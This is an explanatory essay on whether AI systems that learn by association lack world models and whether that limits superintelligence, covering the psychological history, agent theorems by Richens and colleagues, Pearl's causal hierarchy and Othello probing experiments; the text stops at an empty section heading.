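# Does the lack of a world model limit superintelligence? Learned associations, their speed in machines, and recursive self-improvement

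## What do "association" and "world model" mean, and what is in dispute?

In psychology and artificial intelligence, an association is a learned link from a cue to a response or prediction, with no representation of why the link holds. A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, which a system can use to predict the results of actions. Today's leading AI systems learn by adjusting billions of numbers until their outputs fit their training examples, and some researchers think the result is a huge collection of associations. They argue that hard problems require a world model, so such a system can never become a superintelligence, meaning one that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Others reply that these systems acquire world models in training, or can manage without them, or will help invent whatever they lack.

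The answer matters for catastrophic risk because many of the worst scenarios, such as an AI taking control from people who then cannot stop it, depend on a superintelligence. A real limit would delay or rule out those scenarios, but governments and developers who wrongly believed in one would be unprepared for them.

### Associations and heuristics

The theory that thought works by association goes back to the British empiricists. David Hume proposed in the 1730s that ideas follow one another in the mind because the impressions behind them had occurred together, resembled one another or stood as cause and effect. Ivan Pavlov later demonstrated association experimentally by pairing a bell with meat powder until the bell alone made his dogs salivate. Edward Thorndike added the role of consequences after watching cats learn to escape from a box by lifting a lever. His law of effect (1911) holds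 that a response that brings satisfaction becomes more likely when the animal meets the same situation again. B. F. Skinner extended this to behaviour in general under the name of reinforcement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, two ideas form an associative pair when activating one directly activates the other, with no rule or further thought in between. For example, "salt" calls up "pepper". Someone who associates green with toucans will pass from one thought to the other, but this association is not the same as believing that toucans are green.

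A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives the right answer only within a limited range of cases. Unlike a single stored pairing, it can cover cases the learner has never met. Critics of current AI often describe language models as "bags of heuristics", which Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* explains as scores of disconnected rules, some of which may contradict each other.

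### Models in the head

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed the rival view in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism may carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and try out alternatives on the model before it acts. He meant "model" literally, as a physical system whose parts are related to one another in much the same way as those of the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. It combines oscillations in the way that tides do, so its output matches the water level even though it looks nothing like the sea. Modeling also saves money, because an engineer who can reason about a bridge need not build a series of bridges and send a train over each.

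Craik's account of models included association. He suggested that between perceiving and acting, neural patterns in the brain might stimulate other neural patterns, "as in 'association'". On this view, a nervous system could build a model from associations.

Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, sharpened the contrast in 1948 by arguing that a rat learns a "cognitive map", not the chain of turns that the stimulus-response school proposed. In his best-known experiment, rats learned a roundabout path to food, then found it blocked and a fan of new paths open. More rats chose a path that ended a few inches from where the entrance to the food box had been than chose any other, though none had taken it before. The result is less secure than textbooks suggest. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* notes that later findings were complicated, and that by 1996 some researchers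 wanted to drop the assumption that mammals form such maps at all.

### Choosing with and without a model

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, made this dispute a technical distinction. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow. It takes the action with the highest value and corrects the estimate afterwards, without representing what the action will lead to.

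In this field's narrow definition, reported in *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model-based learner has two further functions. The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the system takes action a in state s. The reward function, R(r | s, a), predicts the reward r. To plan, the system uses T to predict the outcomes of several possible action sequences, adds up the rewards that R predicts for each, and chooses the sequence with the highest total.

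Model-free choice takes little computation but needs a lot of experience. One well-known system from 2015 needed the equivalent of 38 days of play for each Atari video game it learned. Model-based choice usually needs less experience and adapts better to change, but it works poorly when the model is wrong or the environment is too complex to model. Humans seem to use both, and a skill that begins as planning can become a habit with practice.

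The distinction between association and model becomes less clear when a system learns its model from data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an Atari system in which a neural network learned to predict a game's next frames and rewards, so that the game-playing agent could practise on those predictions. The network learned everything from associations among actions, observations and rewards, but calling the result a collection of unstructured pairings would be misleading.

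### A town with 100 intersections

A town laid out as a 10 by 10 grid of intersections has 180 street segments, nine in each of the ten rows and nine in each of the ten columns. A driver could go from any of the 100 intersections to any of the other 99, so there are 9,900 possible trips.

One driver works purely by association and has memorised a route for every trip. These routes all work until the town closes a street. To be ready for any single closure, the driver must memorise a new set of 9,900 routes for each of the 180 segments. Two closures can occur in 16,110 combinations and three in 955,860, and each combination needs its own set of routes.

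| Closures the driver must handle | Memorised routes | Entries in a map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 180 |
| Any one | 1,782,000 | 180 |
| Any two | about 159 million | 180 |
| Any three | about 9.5 billion | 180 |

A second driver has a map, a list of the 180 segments with each marked open or closed, and a search procedure. The procedure lists the intersections one open segment away from the start, then those two segments away, and so on until it reaches the destination. It never examines more than 100 intersections, and a closure changes only one entry in the list. The drawback is that this driver must search before each trip, while the first only has to remember.

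Comparing the map with a table overstates the map's advantage, however, because few learners store one entry per case. A third driver might use the heuristic of following the row to the destination's column and then turning. This rule covers all 9,900 trips when every street is open. A patch such as "if the way is blocked, go round the block" handles most single closures, and more patches handle more. So the practical question about a trained network is whether it has compressed its experience into something like a map or into many patches. Closing streets is a good way to test this. In work that Quanta Magazine describes, a language model gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan, but its performance fell sharply when researchers blocked 1% of the streets, equivalent to about two closures in the 180-segment town.

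### A stricter definition, and two loose ones

Nobody can open a neural network and find a list of streets, so researchers need a test for whether a model is there. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose one. They treat a network as a computation in two steps: from an input to a set of internal activations, and from the activations to an output. Behind the input lies some world that produced it. The activations contain a world model if a simple function can read off from them a simplified state of that world. In symbols,

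φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))),

where w is the world, α is the process that turns it into input, f₁ is the first part of the network, g is the simple reading function, and φ is the simplified description that an observer would give by looking at the world directly.

Suppose a network reads a driver's turns as text ("left, straight, right") and predicts the next one. Here φ gives the intersection where the driver is. If a linear function g can recover that intersection from the activations, to a good approximation, then by this definition the network represents the driver's position. Both functions have to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the position itself even if the network had not.

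Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could read the state directly from the input. It must be emergent, meaning that the state can't be read from the output either, because then the task would have forced the network to represent it. It must also be causal, meaning that changing the represented state changes what the network does. They illustrate causality with a network that an earlier team trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

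Under this definition, good behaviour is never enough to show that a network has a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. The network has to represent the current state of the world, but it need not be able to simulate how actions would change that state. A network that tracked the driver's position but had no record of which streets connect would qualify, though it could not plan a detour. The definition also allows for partial cases, in which a network relies on a world model for some of its behaviour and on heuristics for the rest.

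The term "world model" is also used more loosely for video generators. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotics research, cites the chip maker NVIDIA, which defines world models as systems that learn how environments behave and generate videos of them. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that an AI agent can move around in for a few minutes. Such a system may produce convincing pictures without a readable internal state, and Li and colleagues note that networks marketed as world models need not contain one in their sense. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), vision researchers may judge a world model by how faithful its images are and reinforcement-learning researchers by whether it improves performance on a task, so progress under one meaning is little evidence of progress under the other.

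Used even more loosely, "world model" means whatever current AI lacks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) comes close to this. It requires a world model to handle data from every perceptual modality, and it contrasts a "true physical world model" with all the main kinds that researchers build today. A system trained only on text doesn't meet that definition, whatever it can do. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a less demanding definition, which requires only "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. Researchers can test whether a text-only system has these.

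### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections, initially hold no useful information. In the first stage of training, developers have the network predict each next token in enormous quantities of text, compare its prediction with the actual token, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In the second stage, they train it on tasks and feedback. At first this mostly meant that people rewarded the answers they preferred. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts coding or mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Transformer's *Scaling works.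 These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in an online publication about AI, credits this second stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but adds that most of the models' knowledge still comes from the text used in the first.

Both stages have roots in associationist psychology. Next-token prediction resembles Pavlov's conditioning, in which one event comes to predict another. Training by reward resembles Thorndike's trial-and-error learning, in which rewarded actions become more likely.

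### The argument for a limit

The case against superintelligence from learned associations can be set out in three lines.

1. A superintelligence must solve problems that need a world model.
2. Systems that learn associations do not acquire a world model.
3. So systems that learn associations cannot become superintelligent.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus make arguments of this kind, but LeCun's are about language models, which he wants to replace with other neural networks that also learn.

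Premise 2 has to mean that such systems will never acquire a world model, no matter how much they are trained. If it describes only today's systems, the conclusion applies only to them. "World model" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means whatever current AI lacks, premise 2 is true of current systems by definition, but premise 1 becomes hard to believe, because it is not obvious why proving a theorem should require touch or hearing. If it means a video generator, premise 2 is false, because video generators learn from data by the same kind of gradual adjustment. The argument is interesting only if "world model" means something like what Li and colleagues mean by it, plus the ability to predict the results of actions.

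Some critics reject premise 1. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in the late 1980s that explicit representations get in the way and that a machine does better to consult the world directly. A milder criticism is that the premise is too strong, because enough good heuristics may solve many hard problems, or because the model may be outside the system, as when a language model writes a route-finding program and runs it. But according to one theorem, agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. This supports premise 1, but it could also undermine premise 2, since a learning system that became that competent would have acquired a world model.

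Premise 2 faces a more direct challenge, based on the difference between how a system learns and what it has learned. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild accepts that the training of language models is largely associationist. But in *The New Associationism* (2026), he argues that what such training produces "is not itself associationist". He says that the finished system, when it works through a problem step by step, does something closer to reasoning than to conditioning. If he is right, we can't infer from the training method that a system lacks a world model, and researchers have to test trained networks to find out. The results may not all support him, since he grants that general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies unless researchers build in special help.

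A third group of critics can accept both premises and still deny that the conclusion offers much safety. Systems without a world model might do enough AI research to help build a successor that has one, and the limit would then last only until that successor arrived. Transformer reports speculation that AI systems may find the next approach themselves. But inventing a new kind of AI may itself require a world model.

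A separate claim is that machines learn associations so quickly, and can hold so many, that the lack of a world model makes little practical difference. In the town, this is plausible up to a point. A table of the first turn for every trip under every pair of closures would take about 160 megabytes at one byte per entry, which fits on a phone. But the 180 segments can be open or closed in 2¹⁸⁰ ways, roughly a 1 followed by 54 zeros, and no machine will memorise routes for all of them. How well speed can substitute for a model therefore depends on how many of the possible situations occur, and on how well the learner's heuristics work in situations it has never seen.

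## Are there problems that cannot be solved without a world model?

Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that no problem requires a world model. His robots ran on layers of simple reactions, such as steering away from obstacles or wandering, and kept no central map. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a doorway again doesn't need to remember where the doorway was, and so can't be misled by an outdated memory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take Brooks to mean that all intelligent behaviour can arise in agents that perceive and act in a loop without representing the world. They grant that the success of model-free systems at many different tasks has largely supported his view so far.

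But looking shows a robot only what is there now, not what would happen if it took some action. If the action is expensive or irreversible, trying it is a poor way to find out. This suggests that some problems need a model, but it doesn't prove it, since a large enough stock of reactions might solve them too.

A 1970 paper by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby appears to prove the claim in its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcomes under control, as a thermostat does with temperature. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) gives the usual strong reading, that the best possible regulation requires modelling how the system behaves over time.

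The theorem proves less than this. Conant and Ashby call a regulator "good" if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, meaning that it makes them as predictable as possible. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that under several strong assumptions such a regulator must be deterministic, so that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby then interpret this mapping from states to responses as a model of the system. But the mapping may be constant. Suppose a safety device can bring a circuit's voltage to zero by cutting the power, whatever the fault. A device that always cuts the power makes the voltage perfectly predictable, so it counts as a good regulator, but its "model" of the circuit is one response repeated for every fault, which nobody could use to predict anything.

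### What the 2025 theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove the claim in the older paper's title. They claim that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can compute this model from the agent's choices alone.

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function like the one in the previous section, written here as P. Richens and colleagues make these assumptions about it:

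- The number of states is finite, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so there are no dead ends.
- The agent always knows exactly which state it is in.

They also assume that the agent never chooses at random. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition function whose error stays below some limit. This definition is stricter than the one from Li and colleagues in the previous section, which only requires a network to represent the current state.

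The simplest goals in the theorem are to reach a certain state or to take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Deeper goals require the agent to achieve several of these in order, and the depth n is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a broken machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to work, and the proof uses this dependence.

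The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent),

where δ, the failure rate, lies between 0 and 1. This is the regret bound. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

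Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. An experimenter who doesn't know this rate and can't look inside the robot gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can sound its horn and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can flash its light and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its choice between horn and light is a bet on whether the door will open more than k times.

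When k is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a competent robot flashes its light. When k is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it sounds its horn. The experimenter raises k by one at a time until the robot first switches to the horn, and records that value as k*. The estimate of the door's probability is (k* − ½) divided by the number of pushes. This gives 0.25 for ten pushes and 0.295 for a hundred, where the robot switches at k = 30. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

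An imperfect robot makes the switching point less exact. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take a bet that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one, so in the ten-push version it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. Richens and colleagues prove that the resulting error is never larger than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. Each attempt counts as two subgoals, one for reaching the state and taking the action and one for the result. The opening signal adds another, so 5 attempts make a goal of depth 11 and 500 attempts make one of depth 1,001.

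For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 11 is √(0.5 / (10 × 0.9)), or about 0.24, so the extracted model might put a fair coin's chance of heads anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 1,001, n − 1 is a hundred times larger and the bound is ten times smaller, at √(0.5 / (1,000 × 0.9)), or about 0.024, which narrows the range to between 0.476 and 0.524.

| Maximum goal depth | Attempts | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
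|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 (uninformative) |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

The last column shows why Richens and colleagues emphasise long-horizon goals. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still encode a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate on very deep goals.

For rare outcomes, the error bound can be large relative to the true probability. If an event has a true probability of 1% and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 1,001 is about 0.5 percentage points, half the true value. At depth 11, it is nearly five times the true value. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent needs to learn only the more common transitions. An agent could therefore be highly capable in their sense and still badly misjudge unlikely events, including disasters.

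Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the extraction procedure on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At goal depth 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents to 0.066 for the most trained. At depth 100 it fell from 0.156 to 0.032, and going on to depth 600 hardly helped. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound, but the procedure still worked when their average regret was low, which is encouraging for its use on real systems. However, these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model that is known to be there, but it is not evidence that a learner without a built-in model would acquire one.

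### Agents with one-step goals

An agent whose goals all concern the next step may not need a world model. If one lever delivers food on 90% of pulls and another on 80%, the best policy is to pull the first, and it would still be best if the figures were 20% and 10%. The agent has to know which action is better in each situation, but not how likely either is to work.

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem to this effect. They consider an environment in which every action has the same consequences. Any choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer can learn nothing about them from an optimal agent's choices. This proves that the agent doesn't need a model, though it may still have one.

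Associations of the kind Thorndike described are therefore enough for one-step goals. Many of the tasks Brooks's robots performed look like this. Steering away from the nearest obstacle, for example, is a goal for the next moment, and the theorem is consistent with a robot doing it without a map. The same result explains the weakness of the good regulator theorem. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires several coordinated steps.

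The result about one-step goals does not cover language models in the first stage of training, even though they predict one token at a time. At that stage, a model outputs a probability for each possible continuation and does not choose an action to bring about a target state.

### Weaker assumptions

The real world is not fully observed, and most trained agents make some choices at random. Several papers from 2026 examine how much of the theorem still holds under these conditions.

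*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has a 50% chance of success, which is at least half of what the best agent could achieve, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the experimenter can use much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, and still get an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

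Cifuentes extends the result to partly observed environments, where even an agent that sees nothing must encode the transition probabilities if it satisfies the regret bound. He acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. The goals have no deadline, so a blind agent can move at random until it completes the required attempts, and it needs skill only in placing the opening bet. He warns that the result might fail if the goals had deadlines. If the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the underlying states, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

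Nayebi requires an agent to do well on average rather than reasonably well at every goal, which is closer to how developers evaluate real systems. His conclusion is also weaker, because the part of the error bound that comes from the agent's regret does not shrink as goals get deeper and always exceeds the average regret. For partly observed environments, he proves that a competent agent's memory must distinguish between any histories with sufficiently different consequences for the goals in question, a result that Richens and colleagues had left open. He adds that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states "that are never tested by the goals".

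*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most serious criticism. It proves that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions deterministically from its current state and goal, then for any δ below 1, it violates the regret bound on some sufficiently deep goal. This happens because small shortfalls accumulate. If an agent is 99% as likely as an optimal agent to achieve a subgoal, and must achieve it 1,000 times, it is only about 0.004% as likely to succeed overall. So the original theorem's conclusions are strongest for very deep goals, where real agents are least likely to satisfy its premise.

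Lu and colleagues propose certifying the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For an online shopping agent, for example, the steps that matter might be logging in, choosing the right version of an item and submitting the checkout form. The agent can be wrong about the rest of the website and still complete its purchases. Where an agent passes their tests for a particular transition, they bound the error by

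[1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ))] + [δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)].

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.08 at depth 11, much better than the original theorem's 0.24. At depth 1,001 it gives about 0.03, slightly worse than the original 0.024, because the second term does not shrink with depth. The certification procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge against what people already know but cannot certify knowledge of something nobody has measured.

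### Information, compression and training

In this sense, an agent "contains" a world model if its policy encodes the information in one. Richens and colleagues are clear that they do not prove that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, a machine with unlimited memory could store the right action for every state and goal in a table. It would satisfy the regret bound, and the extraction procedure would recover the transition function from its choices. The table therefore contains a world model by the standard of Richens and colleagues, but Li and colleagues would see no use in saying so.

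Someone who thinks associations are enough can therefore accept the theorem and reply that a sufficiently complete set of associations encodes whatever model it requires. But Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. No physical machine could store an answer for each goal, so an agent that handled them all would have to compress its knowledge, and a model is an efficient way to do that. This is a good reason to expect a usable model, but it is not part of the proof, which only requires the agent to do well on a small set of betting goals. A modest table could cover those and still be useless for anything else.

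The theorem also holds regardless of the agent's architecture or how it learned, as Richens and colleagues stress. It supports the premise that superintelligence requires a world model, at least for work that involves long sequences of steps, but not the premise that systems that learn associations never acquire one.

Richens and colleagues express this as "No model-free path to general agents". This is misleading if "model-free" describes a training method, because their theorem allows a model-free method to produce an agent with an implicit model. They also say the result encourages developers to build in explicit models, as LeCun proposes. It may, because such models can make learning more efficient and agents easier to inspect, but the theorem doesn't favour one method over another.

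The theorem also doesn't show that training on behaviour will succeed. A sceptic can argue from it that because a certain kind of system has no accurate model, it will never be competent at a wide range of deep goals. Both sides can accept that such competence requires an accurate model. They disagree about whether trained systems have one, and only experiments such as those on board games and taxi routes can settle that.

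The theorem is also hard to apply to superintelligence because its regret bound compares an agent with the best possible agent, whereas the definition of superintelligence compares it with the best humans. Suppose the best possible agent would complete a 20-year project 90% of the time, people manage it 1% of the time and an AI system manages it 5% of the time. The system succeeds five times as often as people, but its δ is about 0.94. On other deep goals, its success relative to the best possible agent might be close to zero. The system could therefore be superintelligent by the ordinary definition without meeting the theorem's conditions.

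Richens and colleagues conclude from their result that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If a domain is too complex or unpredictable to model accurately, the agent is not guaranteed to achieve long-horizon goals there. It will have to do some of its learning on the job, only as fast as it can interact with its environment. These limits apply however the system learned, and they apply equally to systems with an explicit world model.

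### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

A transition function predicts what follows from an action, so it belongs to the middle of the three levels of causal knowledge that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes.

Association, the lowest level, concerns what people can expect to see given what they have seen, written P(y | x). A sailor who notices that storms follow a falling barometer needle has learned an association. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone did something, written P(y | do(x)). An example is whether a storm would follow if the sailor pushed the needle down by hand. Counterfactuals, the highest level, concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

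Years of barometer readings cannot answer the sailor's question because they fit a world in which the needle causes storms just as well as one in which low air pressure both moves the needle and causes storms. Similarly, knowing the effects of interventions may not settle a counterfactual. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half the patients not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and died without it in the second.

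The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalizes this. For almost every possible causal system, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level undetermined. Additional assumptions can make some of these questions answerable. For example, a researcher who already knows which variables influence which can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone.

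Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of what generates its data. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition by working backwards from the outcome the agent wants. To keep control of that outcome when conditions change, the agent must know how the outcome's immediate causes affect it, what affects those causes, and so on back through everything that influences the outcome. For example, a sailor who relies on a barometer can cope with somebody resetting the needle only by knowing that pressure, not the needle, brings the storm.

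Their theorem and the later one concern different abilities, and Richens and colleagues compare the two. If a machine has two dials that always move together because one drives the other, an agent can predict both perfectly, and so plan for any goal involving them, without knowing which drives which. But it needs to know this if someone disconnects them. Adapting to a changed environment therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

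Nayebi places the extraction results in Pearl's scheme. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, an agent's choices reveal approximate knowledge of what its interventions would do. But they don't generally reveal the answers to counterfactual questions, even when the agent is optimal on all the goals in the test. Answering those questions requires further assumptions about the hidden causes of each outcome. People face the same difficulty, so this is no reason to think that machines in particular are limited.

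### Can a system trained on text get beyond association?

Pearl has described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting, and the causal hierarchy theorem seems to turn this into an argument that language models trained on text are limited to association, the lowest level of the hierarchy. They learn to predict one part of an existing text from another, which is association, and association almost never determines the effects of interventions.

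Observing text differs from observing the things it describes, because text can also report the results of interventions. Suppose an article reports that researchers randomly gave a drug to 200 patients, of whom 140 recovered, and a placebo to another 200, of whom 80 recovered. Someone who has never treated a patient can learn from this that the drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 70%. A network learns the article by association, as a string of tokens, but the article still contains the result of an intervention. Such reports are common in text, for example in repair manuals, laboratory notes and complaints about failed recipes. The causal hierarchy theorem would rule out learning about interventions from text only if the text recorded nothing but passive observations and gave no hint of what causes what.

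Text also contains many misleading associations. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, hospital records will link the drug with death. A system that learned from both trial reports and hospital records would have to tell them apart, but it could repeat a published trial's result without any causal understanding. Predicting the result of an intervention that nobody has reported is a harder test. The theorem does not rule out a text-trained system passing this test, but the trial reports in its training data don't show that it will.

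The inference is weaker still for systems that act. When an AI agent changes a line of code, runs the program and sees which tests fail, it intervenes and observes the result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides enormous amounts of this experience, but unevenly, because experiments on patients or economies are slower and more expensive than experiments on software, and sometimes unethical. An agent's own experience is therefore most useful for learning about software and similar environments. Elsewhere it has to rely heavily on reports from others, much as human experts do.

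### Mathematics and other closed domains

A narrower claim is that some hard problems need no world model because they are closed, meaning that a fixed set of rules settles everything relevant to them. Mathematics and chess are the usual examples. A mathematician can prove that there are infinitely many primes without knowing how objects fall.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects a question to its answer. The reasoner chooses each step, and decides when to stop, based on what it has found so far. The paper contrasts this with "comprehension", which is answering from learned associations between tokens. For example, a model can link "where the people were" with "populated areas" without working anything out. The paper argues that a language model can't carry out a search of unlimited length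 in a single pass through its network, because the number of layers is fixed. The model can get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps, which record its progress and let it continue from there.

Reasoning of this kind doesn't require knowledge of the physical world, but a search needs a way to work out which state each step leads to. The rules for moving pieces provide this in chess, as do the rules of inference in mathematics. These rules describe a domain's states and how they change, so they are a world model of that domain by the definition used here. The model is small and exact, and people can simply supply it. The claim that closed domains need no world model is therefore true only if "world" means the physical world.

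The 2025 theorem illustrates this. When an action's result is certain, P is either 0 or 1, so P(1 − P) is zero, which makes the error bound zero. A competent agent in a fully predictable environment must therefore encode the possible transitions exactly. The theorem would cover a small puzzle whose moves a player can always undo. Strictly, it does not cover mathematics, because mathematics has infinitely many statements, or a single game of chess, because captured pieces never return.

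The rules can also be outside the network. A language model might use learned associations to suggest steps in a proof while a separate program checks each one. The model can often get the rules wrong, as long as the checker catches its mistakes and enough of its suggestions are good. The combined system has an exact model of the domain, although the network may have only heuristics.

Strong chess play depends heavily on those heuristics. Chess has far too many possible games for any machine to search them all, so it must judge which moves deserve attention. In closed domains, a perfect model takes almost no effort to build, and the difficulty is getting good heuristics, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about AI.

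Most cognitive work is less closed than this. No rulebook lists the states of a company or a human body, so anyone predicting how either will respond to a decision has to learn it from evidence. Software engineering is in between, because the rules of a programming language determine what a program does but not whether its users will want it.

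## Do language models contain world models or collections of rules of thumb?

The theorems leave open whether trained networks contain accurate world models, so researchers have looked for them directly. Some search inside a network for a representation of the world. Others check whether its answers are consistent with each other in the way they would be if it had one. Most of the well-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used small networks trained on data from a single game or city. They are old by the standards of current AI, but both sides of the dispute still rely on them.

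### Reading a board from a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the position and current colour of every disc.

For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4, and the network learned only to predict the next one. Nobody told it that there was a board, or that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games do not explain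 this accuracy, because a network retrained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers used a probe to test whether the network represented the board. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, eight in this case, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a second, much smaller network that learns to predict some fact about the world from these activations. Here it learned to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and the researchers then tested it on positions it had not seen. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the probe was not just computing the board itself.

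A probe can find information that a network contains but never uses. To rule this out, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations little by little until the probe read a different colour on one square, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the network relied on this representation, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. It did so almost perfectly, with an average of 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. An edit with no effect would have produced an average of 2.68. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06. Memorised sequences cannot explain this second result, because no game in the training data contained such a board.

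This probe was a small two-layer network. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong about more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had been trained to read the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A linear probe trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right about 99.6% of squares.

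The linear version also made editing simpler. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, and the network then made 0.10 errors per position. Nanda and colleagues could erase a disc the same way. They also found that the network represents which discs each move flips, so it encodes something about how the board changes as well as its current state.

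This network has a world model by the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed. It meets their condition that the output must not reveal the state, since two different boards can allow the same moves. The result extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and that the different models had learned similar features.

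### How the Othello network works out the board

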